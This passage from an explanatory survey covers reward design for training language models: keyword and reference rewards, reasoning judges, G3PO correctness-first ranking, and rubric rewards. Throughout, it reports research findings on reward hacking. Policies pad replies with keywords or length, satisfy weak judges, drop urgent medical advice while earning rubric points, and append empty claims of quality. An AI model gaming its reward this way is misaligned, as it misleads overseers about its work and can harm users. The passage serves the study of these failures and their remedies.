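The last row shows a clear case of reward hacking, in which the policy wrote extremely long replies to fit in more keywords. The full method beat the reward model even on IFEval, which a program grades, by 37.7 to 32.8. It beat imitation with ten times as much data by only 0.6 points here and by 1.3 for a model with 7 billion parameters, though the paper calls this advantage substantial. Preparing the checks cost only about $21, and they added less than 1 percent to training time.

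The main difficulty with the condolence letter is that a beautiful letter about Margaret's laugh scores low if the reference is about her garden. Jiang and colleagues used three references per prompt and counted the best match for each key point, which helps slightly, but three references can't cover all the good letters someone might write.

### Judges that reason before they compare

A reasoning judge can recognize a good letter that shares no words with a reference. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge for creative writing that generates principles for the task, writes a critique of two replies and scores each from 0 to 10. The policy writes a group of replies to each prompt, and one serves as a temporary reference for judging the others. Because the reference comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves. *Writing-Zero* reports steady improvement and much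 better resistance to reward hacking than training with a reward model that outputs only a number.

*Writing-Zero* uses the term loosely when it describes the judge's scores as "reliable verifiable rewards". A program can verify that one score is higher than another, but the scores are still a model's subjective assessment of the writing.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses checkable rewards to train a language model to judge answers, then uses that judge's comparisons of several replies as the reward for training a second model. This worked better than either a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker on math and physics problems, and it also helped with instructions that have no checkable answer. A judge trained on the second model's answers beat a larger model that had only been prompted to judge.

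A judge can also be more accurate than a fixed rule when a right answer exists. Aggarwal and colleagues examined 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and a widely used math checker disagreed about whether an answer matched the answer key, and o3 was right in 94 percent. But a judge trained on problems with known answers mainly learns to find errors, and no equivalent training signal exists for deciding whether a letter is emotionally moving.

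### Using both rewards in one run

Many tasks need a right answer and a good explanation, and the obvious way to reward both is to add two scores. As with helpfulness and harmlessness, a high score for one can then make up for a low score for the other, so a well-presented wrong answer may win. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, avoid this by ranking replies by correctness first. They use a reward model that scores the steps of a solution only to order replies that are equally correct. In a group of *G* replies, each one gets

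A = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (*G* − 1)

so the values run evenly from +2 for the best reply to −2 for the worst. The table compares this with a weighted sum that gives correctness 20 percent of the weight and the step score 80 percent:

| Reply | Correct? | Step score | Weighted sum | G3PO value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.6 | 0.68 | +2 |
| B | Yes | 0.3 | 0.44 | +1 |
| C | No | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
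| D | No | 0.5 | 0.40 | −1 |
| E | No | 0.2 | 0.16 | −2 |

The weighted sum gives the highest reward to Reply C, which is wrong but well presented. G3PO ranks it below both correct replies.

On seven math tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.1 percent when trained with G3PO and 37.4 percent when trained on correctness alone. The best weighted sum, which gave correctness 80 percent of the weight, reached 39.5 percent. Each math result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On four multiple-choice medical tests, G3PO averaged 65.2 percent and correctness-only training averaged 62.7 percent. On open-ended medical answers, which Claude Opus 5 graded using Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, G3PO scored 48.1 percent and correctness-only training scored 45.4 percent.

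Ranking correctness first limited the damage from reward hacking but did not stop it. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, the step score under an ordinary sum rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. With G3PO, the step score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Replies also became nearly twice as long. If every reply in a group is wrong, G3PO ranks them by the step score alone, so the policy can still learn to make wrong answers look better. The method also depends entirely on the checker, so a correct answer that the checker rejects ranks below every answer it accepts.

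G3PO can't help with the condolence letter, because there is no correct letter to rank first. Developers who want a model to handle both letters and math can instead give each prompt the kind of reward that suits it. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 math problems with a checker and 5,000 open-ended prompts with their keyword reward:

| Training prompts | Math tests | Open-ended tests |
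|---|---|---|
| 10,000 math | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 open-ended | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| 5,000 of each, with a reward model for the open-ended half | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The mixed run did almost as well on each kind of test as a run devoted to that kind. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions another project in which checkable rewards and rubrics together worked better than either alone.

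### Separating the rewards into stages

Some developers still prefer to train on the two rewards one after the other. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for an open 10-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Reinforcement learning began with 600 rounds on checkable tasks. StepFun had another model verify each answer four times and kept only the tasks on which all four verdicts agreed. It also dropped tasks that the model being trained always solved or always failed in 24 attempts.

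The next 300 rounds used only prompts without a definite answer. A judge reasoned about each reply, compared it with one from a stronger model and gave it a score. StepFun also penalized replies that mixed languages or showed unjustified confidence, and gave no reward to replies with an invented reference or link. A judge that only looked for the better reply might miss these faults.

Checking and judging are not strictly separate. For general visual tasks, StepFun used a language model to check answers because it could recognize equivalent answers in different formats. The model also rejected right answers reached through faulty reasoning. Using a model probably made the reward more accurate, but it also meant the policy could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, even on "verifiable" tasks.

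### A higher rubric score and a worse reply

Rubrics make it clear what a reward measures, so they should make reward hacking easier to notice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics also prevent it. The study came from Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the two papers share some authors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the replies with the same rubrics.

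Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the policy had just started to get credit for were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Much of what the policy was learning was how to satisfy that judge. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent.

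When the judges made mistakes, they often accepted a reply that met only one part of a two-part criterion. They also gave credit for claims that a reply only implied, or for discussing the right topic without making the required point. Such a judge might accept "Margaret will be missed" as a specific memory of her. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's medical replies with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness,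 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 percent of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent went to getting facts right or leaving things out. It is much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading or tedious than to list what it should contain. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. Removing the criteria about mistakes did not change their model's score, and they suspected that language models are bad at anticipating which mistakes matter.

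This makes the earlier gains on HealthBench harder to interpret. HealthBench also grades replies with rubrics, and about three-quarters of the rubric weight is for including particular content. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same disagreement between grades given with and without a rubric on HealthBench questions, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a better reply. No people judged the replies in this comparison, although the panel's rubric grades had agreed with those of human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

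### Making up for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the way rubric scores are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on detailed criteria, the kind rewarded in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether the reply clearly tells a user to seek emergency care. A language model did the scoring, so this isn't direct evidence of what physicians would think of the replies.

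When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a reply of nearly 11,000 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. When the reward is a weighted sum, a reply can miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy advice. The researchers showed this by editing 300 of the original model's answers. Mentioning a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

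Their solution is to put related criteria into groups and give credit only if a reply meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90 percent of the time each and the hard one 20 percent of the time. Under a weighted sum, a 10-point improvement on any of them raises the average reward by the same amount. With grouping, if the criteria are independent, improving the hard one raises it 4.5 times as much as improving either of the others, because the other two are usually met already. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if it applies.

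This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still much lower than the untrained model's 54.1, without lowering the score on detailed criteria. Shortening the answers by 42 percent did not help, so length alone did not explain the low score.

### Empty claims and related judges

A policy can also learn to earn credit from the judge by claiming that its answer is correct or meets the criteria, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports. A condolence letter might end with "This letter is warm, personal and respectful", which adds nothing for Daniel. After 600 steps in one run, all eight replies received full marks on 41.2 percent of prompts, so the rubric could not distinguish between them. The scores fell when the researchers regraded the replies with a judge that had to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

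Genuine content can fool judges too. Chen and colleagues, who tested AI judges on long texts, describe a computational chemistry report of about 12,000 tokens. The user wanted to know how to set the direction of an electric field when a molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report covered plenty of background but devoted only a few sentences to that question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, whereas the human score was 5.87.

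Using a related model to check the results can hide such problems. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge also scored the replies lower after training, but the drop was smaller than with an unrelated judge. The share of the physicians' criteria on which the related judge passed a reply and the unrelated judge failed it rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. The policy had apparently learned to write replies that this family of judges would pass.

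A judge might also favor writing that resembles its own, and this bias is harder to separate from real quality. Jiang and colleagues used reference answers from one OpenAI model and had another OpenAI model grade at least one of their tests. When they replaced the references with answers from Llama 3 70B, the trained model's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9. Llama may have written worse references, or the judge may have preferred the style of OpenAI models. Ratings from human readers who didn't know which model wrote each reply could help settle this.

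### Changing the rubric and the judge

Supporters of rubrics can point out that many of these failures have remedies. In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, a stronger judge roughly halved the overall decline in the quality of medical replies, and helped even more in science. Supporters also cite projects that update the rubric during training by comparing pairs of replies, since no one can anticipate every bad habit a policy will develop. If condolence letters start filling up with offers of help, for instance, the comparison could lead to a new criterion against this.

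*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing during training. This can reduce the reward for exploiting a flaw, but it can't add a missing criterion. To check whether reward hacking was getting worse, the researchers had the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same replies every 20 steps. If only the training judge's score rises, the developer should stop training.

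Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require the panel's scores. They give the policy the rubric, let it write replies, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same replies without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the difference between the two likelihoods shrinks. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score gave no useful warning. However, the measure can't detect a fault in the rubric itself, because the policy may be learning a bad rubric very well.

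### What a rubric can't settle about a letter

Most of the serious failures above involve medicine or science, where a long answer can hide an error or delay urgent advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested models trained on writing rubrics. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in at least 98 percent of comparisons. If those judges can recognize good writing, rubrics may work better for training a model to write a condolence letter than to answer a question about a baby's fever.

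Rubrics may not make subjective quality easier to check. Chen and colleagues gave eight configurations of AI judges task-specific rubrics and measured how often they agreed with people. On one set of research reports, the rubrics raised average agreement from 55 to 71 percent. On creative writing from WritingPreferenceBench, it was 58 percent with or without them.
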